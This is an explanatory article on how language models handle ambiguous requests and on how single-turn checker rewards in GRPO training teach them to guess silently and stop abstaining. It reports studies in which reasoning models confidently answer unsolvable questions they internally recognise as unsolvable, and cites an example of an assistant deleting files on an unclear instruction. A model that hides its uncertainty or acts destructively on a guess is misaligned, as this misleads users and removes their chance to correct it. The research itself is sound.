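# Clarifying questions and silent assumptions: how language models are trained and tested on ambiguous tasks

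## What a model can do when a task has several readings

In research on language models, clarification means finding out what a user wants when the request leaves it open. People write requests quickly, for a reader they assume shares their situation, and the wording often fits more than one task. A model can ask which task the user means, or it can choose one itself, with or without telling the user. Which of these it does depends a good deal on its training, and one common kind of training scores a single final answer against a stored answer key.

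A table in a company's accounts lists the operating loss carryforward (the tax benefit a company can still draw from past losses) for 2018 and 2019. A user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The user means the amount as of December 31, 2019, which is 73,260, but doesn't give the year. A model guided only by a prompt answered 131,028, which merges the two years and is correct for neither. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) use this example in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* to illustrate CIGAsk, their method for training models to ask clarifying questions. The question comes from a financial dataset described in *PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022), for which annotators made clear questions ambiguous by leaving out one entity.

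Either cell of the table is easy to read, so the difficulty lies in the request. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) attributes it to people's habit of leaving out what seems obvious to them, which can leave several reasonable interpretations. Conversation makes this worse. Deng and colleagues point out that users ask follow-up questions without repeating what they said before, as in "How about that for EMEA?", which makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous question.

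### Ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory instructions

A *reading* is a reasonable interpretation of an instruction. A task is *ambiguous* when its wording has two or more readings that lead to different correct results. It is *underspecified* when it lacks information needed to complete it correctly. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts a task as underspecified only when the missing information would stop an expert from producing a successful solution. Instructions are *contradictory* when they contain two requirements that no single result can satisfy together.

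The Python function `incr_list` shows how a task description can be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The original task is to return a list with its elements incremented by 1, with examples such as [1, 2, 3] becoming [2, 3, 4]. In *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) rewrote the description by hand. In the ambiguous version, the elements are incremented "by a number". The incomplete version stops after "incremented" and omits the examples. The contradictory version still specifies an increment of 1, but its example turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 4, 5].

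The ambiguous version is less ambiguous than it looks, because it keeps the original examples, which show that the number is 1. Wu and Fard found that shortening "sort the array descendingly" to "sort the array" may prompt no question, since the function signature or the test cases can reveal the direction. They therefore often added the wrong alternative to the text as well ("descendingly or ascendingly"). Whether a task is ambiguous depends on everything the model can consult, not only on the wording of the request.

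Larger codebases provide less artificial cases. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a parser that needs a fallback value for failed input, but nobody has specified one (missing information). Another task requires the epoch segment of a version string to be handled "appropriately", but a programmer could consistently strip it, normalize it or delegate it to other code (ambiguity). In a third task, one requirement gives administrators a special privilege and guidance from another source denies it.

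The categories overlap. The carryforward question is underspecified because it omits the year, and it is also ambiguous because the table has exactly two years, which gives it two readings. The distinction still has some practical use, because a model can often list the possible readings of an ambiguous task, whereas a missing fallback value could be almost anything. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 48 agent tasks. In one task, the original instruction asked for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary, and the version with missing information named the file but did not say what to produce. On average across 20 systems, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether the problem was in the goal, the context or the constraints on what the agent may do. Some of that difference may reflect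 how much of the original instruction each version keeps.

### Five possible responses

The table below sets out the options for a model that has the carryforward question in front of it.

| Response | What it looks like in the example |
|---|---|
| Silent assumption | "73,260." |
| Stated assumption | "73,260, assuming you mean the end of 2019." |
| Several answers | 73,260 for 2019 and the other amount for 2018, each with its year |
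| Clarifying question | "Which period are you asking about?", and then 73,260 once the user has replied |
| Refusal | "I can't answer this, because the question doesn't give a year." |

A *silent assumption* is a reading the model chooses, or a detail it fills in, without telling the user. The bare figure 73,260 happens to be right for this user, but someone else could type the same words, mean 2018, and get the same figure with no sign that the model had made a choice. The harm is usually small when the answer is a number in a chat, but it grows when the model can act. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

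A *stated assumption* is the same choice, disclosed together with the work. The user reads a few extra words but doesn't have to wait, and a user who meant 2018 can object at once. Stating the assumption protects the user only if they read it and the step can be undone. A note that the assistant took "clean up" to mean "delete" doesn't help if the deletion is permanent.

Giving several answers works well when a question could refer to either of two years in a table, but it scales badly. Trinh and colleagues put three to five independent gaps into each of their tasks. Even with only two readings per gap, each task has 8 to 32 combinations, which is more versions of a patch than a user would want.

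A *clarifying question* is meant to establish which reading is correct or to obtain a missing detail, and its wording matters. The model that answered 131,028 had first asked, "Could you provide more context?" The reply only restated that the user was asking about the operating loss carryforward. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, and the reply resolved the ambiguity.

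A model that refuses also avoids giving the wrong figure, but the user has to start again. Refusing makes more sense when the instructions contradict each other and nobody is available to say which one takes priority.

A model can combine these responses, for instance by doing the part that every reading shares and asking about the rest. OpenAI's guidance recommends two of them in a single guideline, which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." It is difficult to decide when a question is appropriate.

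The earliest research on these choices studied human conversation. In *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, Purver, Ginzburg and Healey (2001) catalogued the forms and meanings of clarification requests in a corpus of conversation and found that certain forms go with certain meanings. Work on ambiguous question answering grew quickly from 2020, when Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) reported in *AmbigQA* that over half the questions in NQ-Open, a standard set of factual questions, were ambiguous. They proposed the approach in the third row of the table, which is to find every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each one. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposed asking the user instead, and supplied 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarification question. Researchers then turned to coding, first with short functions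 like `incr_list` and later with agents, which are models that edit files and run commands over many steps. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave such agents shortened reports of real software bugs and found that most of the models went ahead without asking questions unless a prompt pushed them to ask.

### How developers train a model to respond

Before the training described here, a model has learned to continue text. Given the start of a sentence about the American president in 2006, it will finish the sentence and then keep going, adding dates and other page elements. Developers turn the model into an assistant in stages, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups the methods into three categories.

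*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to predict good responses to example requests, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model learns the format of an answer and the habit of following instructions. It also learns to handle unclear requests the way the examples do, so if every example answers straight away, the model will too.

*Preference training* works on whole responses. People compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the assistant so its replies score higher. Lambert describes the effect as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

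*Reinforcement learning with a checker* replaces the human judgment with a program. The model attempts a task, and a *checker* (a test suite, an answer key or another automatic scorer) computes a reward from the result. This method, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer matches the key or code passes its tests. When the checker scores one response and the user has no chance to reply, the reward is a *single-turn verifiable reward*.

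The reward still has to become a change in the model, and much of the work on clarification uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, for that step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For each prompt the model produces a group of G responses, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. The *advantage* of response i measures how far its reward lies above or below the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

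Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, training limits how much any one update can gain from shifting a token's probability and penalizes drift from a fixed reference copy. GRPO uses the group average to estimate the expected reward, whereas older methods train a separate model, called a critic, to do this.

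Suppose the answer key for the carryforward question is 73,260, and a matching answer scores 1 while any other scores 0. The model produces five answers: 73,260 twice, the 2018 amount twice and 131,028 once. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each matching answer has an advantage of about +1.22 and each of the others about −0.82. (These figures use a variance calculated by dividing by five. The other common convention, dividing by four, gives +1.10 and −0.73, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the quality of the estimate.) If all five answers had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

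To give the model someone to ask, researchers add a *simulated user*, a language model or lookup program that has the full specification and answers the trained model's questions. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and gave it both the ambiguous question and the intended one. They instructed it not to reveal any figures, to give only the one detail the question is about, and to push back when a question is vague. In the example, "Could you provide more context?" failed partly because that last instruction kept the simulated user from volunteering the year, which a real accountant might well have done.

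### Why a matching guess is a problem of reward specification

A reward specification is the rule that turns what developers want into a numerical score. In the carryforward case, they want the model to give the amount the user meant, and the rule rewards an answer that matches 73,260. Such an answer is often what the developers want, but not when the model reaches it without having understood the request.

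Of the two matching answers in the earlier group of five, one might have come from noticing that the user's previous questions were all about 2019, and the other from taking whichever column came first. Both have an advantage of +1.22. The basic version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* assigns that value to every token of the response, so the update reinforces the arbitrary choice of column along with the correct lookup. A response that disclosed its assumption would not receive a higher reward than one that hid it.

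Tests of finished models can have the same flaw. Trinh and colleagues observe that on standard coding benchmarks, an agent that guesses a missing requirement and happens to be right gets the same score as one that asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues may have found an example. They removed information from bug reports, and one of the models they tested, Qwen 3 Coder, filled it in from its internal knowledge. They suspect that its correct assumptions inflated its score.

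Someone who names no year usually wants the latest one, and a model that assumes this has learned something true about people. Rewarding a model for matching the answer key can teach it such conventions, and a model that asked about all of them would be tiresome. But the score doesn't distinguish conventions that users share from those shared only by the people who wrote the answer key, and it never rewards the model for noticing that there was a choice to make. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) makes the related point that developers train models mainly to answer questions, and much less to judge when a question needs clarifying.

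Greater skill at the task would not close the gap either, since a model that can look up the amounts for both years perfectly still has to pick one. If the answer key were changed to the 2018 amount and the prompt stayed the same, the answer that scored 1 would score 0.

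## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

A clarifying question takes some of the user's time and helps only if the reply could change what the model does next. Decision theorists measure that help as the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learns something first. The idea dates from the 1960s, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that have to choose between asking and acting.

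### Deriving the rule

Suppose a model gives each reading θ of a request a probability b(θ), and U(θ, d) is the value to the user of response d when θ is what they meant. A model that acts at once should pick the response with the highest expected value:

$$V(b) = \max_d \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, d)$$

If the model asks question q and receives reply y, its probabilities change to b_y, and it picks the best response for those instead. It doesn't know the reply in advance, so it averages over the possible replies, weighting each by its probability. Subtracting the value of acting at once gives the value of the question:

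$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The model should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c, the cost of the question to the user, and respond otherwise.

Suppose that in the carryforward question, the model assigns probability 0.7 to the user meaning 2019 and 0.3 to 2018. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering for 2019 immediately is worth 0.7 on average. Asking which year the user means, and getting a clear reply, is worth 1 − c, where c is the burden of the question on the user, measured in the same units as the answer. Asking is therefore better when c is below 0.3. A c of 0.3 describes a user who would give up 30% of the value of a right answer to avoid the question.

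When a wrong response does more harm, asking is worthwhile at higher values of c. If a wrong response has a value of −2 because the damage must be repaired, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1. Asking is then better whenever c is below 0.9, even though the model's confidence in its reading is still 0.7.

Users don't always give a usable reply. They may not know the answer, or the question may be as vague as "Could you provide more context?" If a usable reply comes with probability a, and the model otherwise falls back on its best guess, the 0.3 threshold becomes 0.3a. A question that works half the time is worth asking only if it costs less than 0.15. In general, with p for the probability of the likeliest reading, a question that would settle the matter is worth asking when

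$$c < a\,(1 - p)\,(U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{wrong}})$$

Under the value-of-information rule, a model can be unsure and still not ask. If the loss carryforward had been the same in both years, the model would be just as uncertain about the year (an entropy of 0.88 bits), but asking would not help because either reply would lead to the same figure. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared this rule with methods that aim to reduce uncertainty, using GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous factual questions. The uncertainty-reducing methods achieved similar correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Some training methods have the same weakness because they reward questions for reducing uncertainty.

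The calculation so far assumes that the conversation ends with the answer, but in a chat the user can often reply "no, I meant 2018". If such a correction lowers the value by k and always works, answering at once is worth 1 − 0.3k, and asking first is better only when c is below 0.3k. When correcting the model takes no more effort than answering its question, the model should just answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by letting a simulated user correct wrong answers. With a small Llama model, allowing corrections led their method to ask fewer questions and need fewer exchanges overall, while every other method they tried needed more exchanges.

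### From ranking questions to deciding whether to ask

Researchers first used the calculation in work on clarifying questions to choose which question to ask. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) imagined someone asking an online forum for help with environment variables on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question, because the poster can answer it and the answer will probably matter. Asking for the make of their wifi card wouldn't help, because the answer is irrelevant to the problem. Asking whether they run one exact version of the kernel will probably get a "no", from which the helper would learn little.

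Rao and Daumé scored each question by the expected usefulness of the post with the answer added, which they call the expected value of perfect information. Their system found the ten most similar posts, took the questions people had asked there as candidates, and used neural networks to estimate how likely each answer was and how much it would improve the post. They trained it on 77,097 sets of post, question and answer from three StackExchange forums. Their formula doesn't subtract the value of the post as it stands. This doesn't affect the ranking, since the same amount would be subtracted for every question, but it means a helper can't use the score to decide whether to ask at all.

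Which good question a model picks may also matter less than one would think. Rao and Daumé hired ten experts to mark the best question for each of 500 posts, with two experts per post. The pairs rarely agreed (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.15). When one expert's favourite only had to be acceptable to the other, agreement rose to 0.87.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, studied how to decide whether to ask. They limited a system to asking questions on a fixed share of requests, such as 10%, and measured how much its answers improved when it asked about the requests it thought would benefit most. The limit creates a cutoff that plays the role of c, so they didn't have to specify a cost. They also stressed that many ambiguous wordings have one dominant reading. "She's from Boston" could mean Boston, Georgia, but asking would waste the user's time,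 because p in the formula is close to 1 and the value of the question is close to zero.

An agent that calls software tools has a more definite list of things it might not know. A booking tool, for example, has named fields that each accept certain values. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) use that list to compute the value of a question directly. If a cabin-class field accepts three values and the user has named none, each possible booking gets a certainty of 1/3, and a question that settles the class has a value of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The agent scores each question by taking its value and subtracting a penalty for each time it has already asked about the same field. It stops asking when the highest score is small compared with its certainty in the most likely booking.

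On the ambiguous requests in the paper's own benchmark, with GPT-4o, this agent got 59.7% of tool calls completely right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The strongest alternative, which had the same information about the tools in its prompt, got 55.7% right and asked 2.56 questions. But the agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request specified everything. This may be partly because the repetition penalty doesn't apply to the first question about a field, and because the agent treats all allowed values as equally likely, even though most people fly economy. If two values actually had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, assuming equal odds would raise the calculated value of asking from 0.3 to 0.5.

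### Measuring regret over a whole conversation

A model can ask a sensible question and still handle the conversation badly, by ignoring the reply or asking three more questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the whole conversation. Each item in its benchmark, RegretBench, starts with an ambiguous request, such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", and lists the possible intents (the paper's word for readings). The simulated user has one of these intents in mind. The item also lists the details that distinguish the intents, and each detail defines one *ask action*. For example, if a question could be about a male or a female contestant, one ask action is to ask for the contestant's gender.

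The model being tested sees only the request and the conversation. It writes questions in its own words, and the benchmark software matches each one to the closest ask action or marks it as unsupported. A supported question normally gets an informative reply, which the software uses to update the probabilities of the intents. The model can ask for up to five turns. Its reward for a conversation is

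$$R = U - C - P$$

where U is 1 if the final answer matches the hidden intent and 0 if it doesn't, C is proportional to the number of tokens the model produced, and P adds up penalties for things like unsupported questions, asking again when the intent is already clear, and never committing to an answer. The benchmark runs each item with every possible intent and averages the results.

*Regret* compares that average with what a reference planner earns. The planner is a program that works with the same intents, ask actions, costs and limit on turns:

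$$\text{Regret} = R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{model}}$$

Ta and colleagues also divide each item's regret by the planner's advantage over the best strategy that answers immediately. A score of 0 matches the planner, 1 matches the best immediate-answer strategy, and anything above 1 is worse than that strategy.

They tested models on factual questions with a cooperative simulated user. Six of the results show the range:

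| Model | Correct intent | Question turns | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.624 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.274 | 1.02 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.236 | 8.75 |

GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right intent equally often, but Scout needed almost twice as many turns, so by this measure its users would have done about as well with an immediate guess. K2-V2 hardly ever asked questions and was usually wrong. K2Think V2 asked about four per conversation and produced so much text that the burden of reading it outweighed the benefit of its correct answers. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved less than half of the planner's gain from clarifying.

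That last comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the planner is given the list of intents and ask actions and the models aren't. In most rows of the results, reward and regret add up to almost exactly 1, so the planner's reward must be close to the maximum, and regret adds little information beyond the reward.

The choice of items also favours asking. Ta and colleagues removed questions with one dominant reading, such as "What is Neymar known for?", and they count the remaining intents as equally likely. If a request had one reading with probability 0.7 and another with 0.3, the score would treat each as 0.5. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether a model asks useful questions and stops in time, but a poor test of whether it avoids unnecessary questions. It also does not vary the stakes, since every wrong answer scores 0.

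Less helpful users lowered every score. When the simulated user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash went from 1.07 to 1.98 turns and its reward fell from 0.566 to 0.433. With a user who sometimes contradicted themselves, its reward fell to 0.400. Llama 4 Maverick's reward fell less, from 0.565 to 0.529 with vague users and 0.490 with contradictory ones, and by asking more it found the right intent about as often as before. In a separate test on product searches, Maverick had the highest reward of three models, at 0.470, while Grok 4.1 Fast asked the most and had a reward slightly below zero. Short instructions on when to ask, with examples, slightly raised Qwen's reward with cooperative users, to 0.586.

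### What questions cost people

RegretBench penalizes a model for the tokens it writes, which is a poor measure of the user's effort. A short question like "What is your tax reference number?" might require someone to search through their files. Studies with people give a better idea of c, although none measures it relative to the value of a right answer.

The time users spend answering is the easiest burden of a clarifying question to measure. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people searching for a product took 7.1 seconds on average to answer a question, with a median of about 5 seconds, and 98% said the questions were easy. The number of questions they were willing to answer ranged from 2 to 48. The reasons they could give for stopping included being tired of answering and finding the questions irrelevant.

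If time were all that mattered, the rule would favour asking fairly often. If a wrong answer takes the user a minute to notice and fix, a seven-second question saves time on average once the chance of a wrong guess is above about 12%. This assumes the user is there to answer right away. Someone who has given an agent a long task and gone to lunch may not see the question for an hour, so in long tasks the timing of a question matters too.

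Busy people also mind the interruption itself. Participants in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) rated a robot that asked about their goals as helpful and only slightly distracting, but did not find the interaction very comfortable. In web search, *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) links higher satisfaction to longer questions that focus on a particular aspect of the search, so word count would be a poor measure of a question's burden there too.

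Some people like being asked clarifying questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) compared an assistant with and without them, and reports that people who answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check the result. Their trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly, and neither did their ratings of the responses' usefulness (5.6 with questions, 5.4 without). For these users, part of c may even have been negative. But feeling less need to double-check is only a benefit if the answer is right.

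The same study gives a reason to be careful about relying on corrections. Participants rated responses that contained an error only 0.35 points less useful than correct ones. A user who barely marks down a wrong answer may not have noticed the error, and in that case won't make the correction that was supposed to limit the harm of a wrong guess.

### Whether models' probabilities are good enough

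The rule needs probabilities, and a language model's probabilities may be wrong. A model is *calibrated* if the things it gives a 70% chance turn out true about 70% of the time. Suppose the true odds in the carryforward case are 0.7 and 0.3, but the model is 95% sure of 2019. It will put the value of asking at 0.05 instead of 0.3. This error does harm only when a question costs between 0.05 and 0.3, because the model then doesn't ask when it should. If a wrong answer scores −2, the harmful range widens to between 0.15 and 0.9, so overconfidence does more harm when asking is more valuable.

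Early evidence on how well models judge when to ask was discouraging. Zhang and Choi had a model write a clarifying question, sample ten possible replies to it and measure how much they varied. If the replies vary widely, the request is probably ambiguous. This was meant to separate doubt about what the user wants from not knowing the answer, which a reply from the user can't fix. They scored the method by how often it ranked a request that clarification would improve above one it wouldn't, where 0.5 is chance. It scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and some of the methods they compared it with did worse than chance. The method was still of some use. With GPT-3 on factual questions, asking about the 10% of requests it picked captured 17% of the improvement that asking about all of them would have brought. The models in that experiment, GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, are several generations old.

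Dong and colleagues tested the full rule on newer models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by asking them for explicit probabilities. The models were reasonably calibrated when guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers and less so when diagnosing a disease. With Gemini on a mixture of the two games, the rule beat every tuned alternative when the penalty per question was low, for example by 5.01 points to 3.65 at a penalty of 0.05. At 0.10 it lost to a simple confidence threshold, 1.38 to 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 that a model would have scored by never asking. With accurate probabilities, the rule shouldn't on average do worse than never asking, so Gemini probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

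The results of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues fit this pattern. Their method relies on rough beliefs about what the user wants, which it forms by having a language model propose a handful of possibilities and score how well each fits the conversation. On household tasks such as making breakfast to a person's taste, it satisfied 56 to 59% of the simulated user's preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. But the penalty for each question was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, and with a penalty that small, even a poor estimate will usually lead to the right decision about whether to ask.

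A model left to judge for itself when to ask still relies on the same uncertain beliefs. Dong and colleagues found that a prompt telling the model to ask when it needed to did consistently worse than the more structured methods. More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, reasoning models asked very few questions once their reasoning effort was set above low. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instead has the agent report separate uncertainty scores with every action, which developers can check against what the user wanted.

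## Why single-turn checkers reward silent guesses

Suppose the person who wrote the carryforward question as a training task had 2018 in mind, so the checker accepts only the 2018 amount. The model produces eight responses. Five give the figure for 2018, two give the figure for 2019, and one asks, "Which year do you mean?" The checker finds no matching figure in the question, so the five score 1 and the other three score 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, which gives these advantages:

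$$\hat{A}_{2018} = \frac{1 - 0.625}{0.484} \approx +0.77 \qquad \hat{A}_{2019} = \hat{A}_{\text{question}} = \frac{0 - 0.625}{0.484} \approx -1.29$$

The update discourages the question exactly as strongly as it discourages the wrong figure.

Over many such tasks, the model learns whichever reading the task writers usually had in mind. If the answer keys were based on 2018 in half of the tasks and 2019 in the other half, and the wording didn't indicate which, the training updates toward the two years would roughly cancel out. Training would still discourage asking, because a question scores 0 under either key. A question's advantage is negative when any response in the group matches the key and zero when none does.

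GRPO can only adjust responses that the model produces. As clarifying questions become rarer, fewer groups contain one. Eventually all eight responses give the 2018 amount, and the reward provides no further training signal on this task. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy may still bring back a little of the old behaviour.

### The argument about exams

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made a general version of this argument about models that lack a fact they are asked for. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They compare such models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise a student's score but can't lower it.

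The formal version defines a grader as *binary* if it gives every response either 0 or 1, gives at least one response 1, and gives every abstention 0. The test-taker doesn't know the answer key but has beliefs about it. Whatever those beliefs are, at least one response has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero, while the expected score of "I don't know" is zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, even when the best guess has only a 1% chance of being right.

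Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks. They examined ten popular ones and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing invented facts. Developers who want to rank high on leaderboards therefore have little reason to train models to admit uncertainty.

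The proof applies unchanged to clarifying questions, since a question also scores 0, and Kalai and colleagues list requests for clarification among the responses that binary grading doesn't credit. Their theory of errors is harder to extend because it defines an error using only the prompt and the response. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones doesn't count as an error. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding this kind of hidden context to the theory.

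Unlike "I don't know", which is useful as soon as the user reads it, a clarifying question is worth little until the user answers and the model uses the reply. A single-turn checker ends the exchange before that point, so it can't measure the question's value.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

Most measurements of this effect concern *abstention*, or holding back a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts "I don't know", a remark about what is missing and a request for clarification all as abstention, so a model can abstain less without asking fewer clarifying questions. The benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

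Abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average for two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, than for the ordinary models they were fine-tuned from. Giving s1.1 more room to reason made its answers more accurate, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway.

Neither model gives direct evidence about checkers, because both learned to reason by imitating other models' worked solutions. Tülu 3 is a better test, since its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell after reinforcement learning with a checker. But for questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply in the supervised stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training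 data contained too few prompts of that kind.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, and told the models they could answer "I don't know". On unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or below. The "tax" in the title is this loss of the ability to refuse.

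Training with GRPO had the same effect on factual questions. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a right-or-wrong reward and tested it without search results. Before training, it answered 22.7% of questions correctly and 61.4% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 16%. Afterwards, it abstained on less than 1%. Correct answers rose to 28.6% and wrong answers to 70.6%, so more of the lost abstentions became wrong answers than correct ones.

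In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining, although only four of the six pairs drove that result. On unanswerable problems, the reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify what was missing, but then continued reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. They seem to detect unsolvable problems more often than they act on them, as one would expect if the reward never favors doing so.

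The evidence is not all consistent. Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, and a prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning models and ordinary ones. The models in all these experiments are small or old by current standards.

### What single-turn rewards do well

Developers have good reasons to use these rewards. They take less work, because nobody has to build a simulated user, which would introduce errors of its own. A checker also gives the same output the same score every time, and a confident tone doesn't raise that score. Training with such scores makes models better at their tasks. Among the methods Wei and colleagues compared, the right-or-wrong reward produced the highest average accuracy for both models, with and without search results. With search results, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 37.7% to 52.2%.

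On a clear task, a clarifying question should score 0, because it only wastes the user's time. If the reward is wrong only on ambiguous tasks, developers could leave those tasks out.

### Three repairs within one turn

Removing ambiguous tasks would stop training from rewarding arbitrary picks, but it wouldn't teach the model to ask, or even preserve its existing willingness to ask. When answering is the right response to every training task, a model can learn to answer everything. Song and colleagues trained models mostly on maths competition problems, which are carefully written to be clear, and the models still stopped refusing unanswerable problems elsewhere.

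Ambiguous tasks are also hard to find. Song and colleagues had a language model alter problems to make them unanswerable, and two of the researchers checked samples by hand. They agreed only moderately on which alterations had worked, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52.

Developers can instead keep the ambiguous tasks, label them as ambiguous and accept a question as the correct output. In the group of eight, the question would then score 1 and the seven figures would score 0, giving advantages of about +2.65 and −0.38. Song and colleagues tested this with "I don't know" in place of a question. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only refusals on those problems. The table compares standard training with this mixture on unanswerable maths problems and on AMC 23, a set of 40 competition problems.

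| Model | Refusals, standard | Refusals, with 10% unanswerable | AMC 23 accuracy, standard | AMC 23 accuracy, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 57% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 15% | 12% |

The method worked well for three of the models. The smallest model lost ten points of accuracy and barely learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the mixture. Accuracy on easier problems fell less, by at most five points on grade-school maths.

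Refusals also spread to factual questions with no known answer, where Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94%. But Song and colleagues measured accuracy only on mathematics, so a model that had begun to refuse most factual questions, including those with known answers, would have scored just as well.

If a label records only whether the model asked for clarification, "Could you provide more context?" earns the same reward as "Which period are you asking about?" *Abstain-R1* (2026) addresses this by giving a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable problem and another 0.7 if a second model confirms that the response correctly identifies the missing information.

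The label still has only two values, which is a problem. "She's from Boston" is technically ambiguous, so if a strict labeller marked it that way, training would reward a question that nobody wants and punish an answer that states its assumption. Labels can also be wrong. Song and colleagues found in their own check that about 13% of the problems that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, had altered for their training set weren't properly unanswerable.

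A fixed payment needs no labels. On every task, the checker gives 1 for a match, 0 for a wrong answer and *t* for any question or abstention. If the model's best answer matches with probability *p*, answering earns *p* on average and asking earns *t*, so asking pays whenever

$$p < t$$

In the group of eight, five of the seven answers match, so asking beats answering there only if *t* is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

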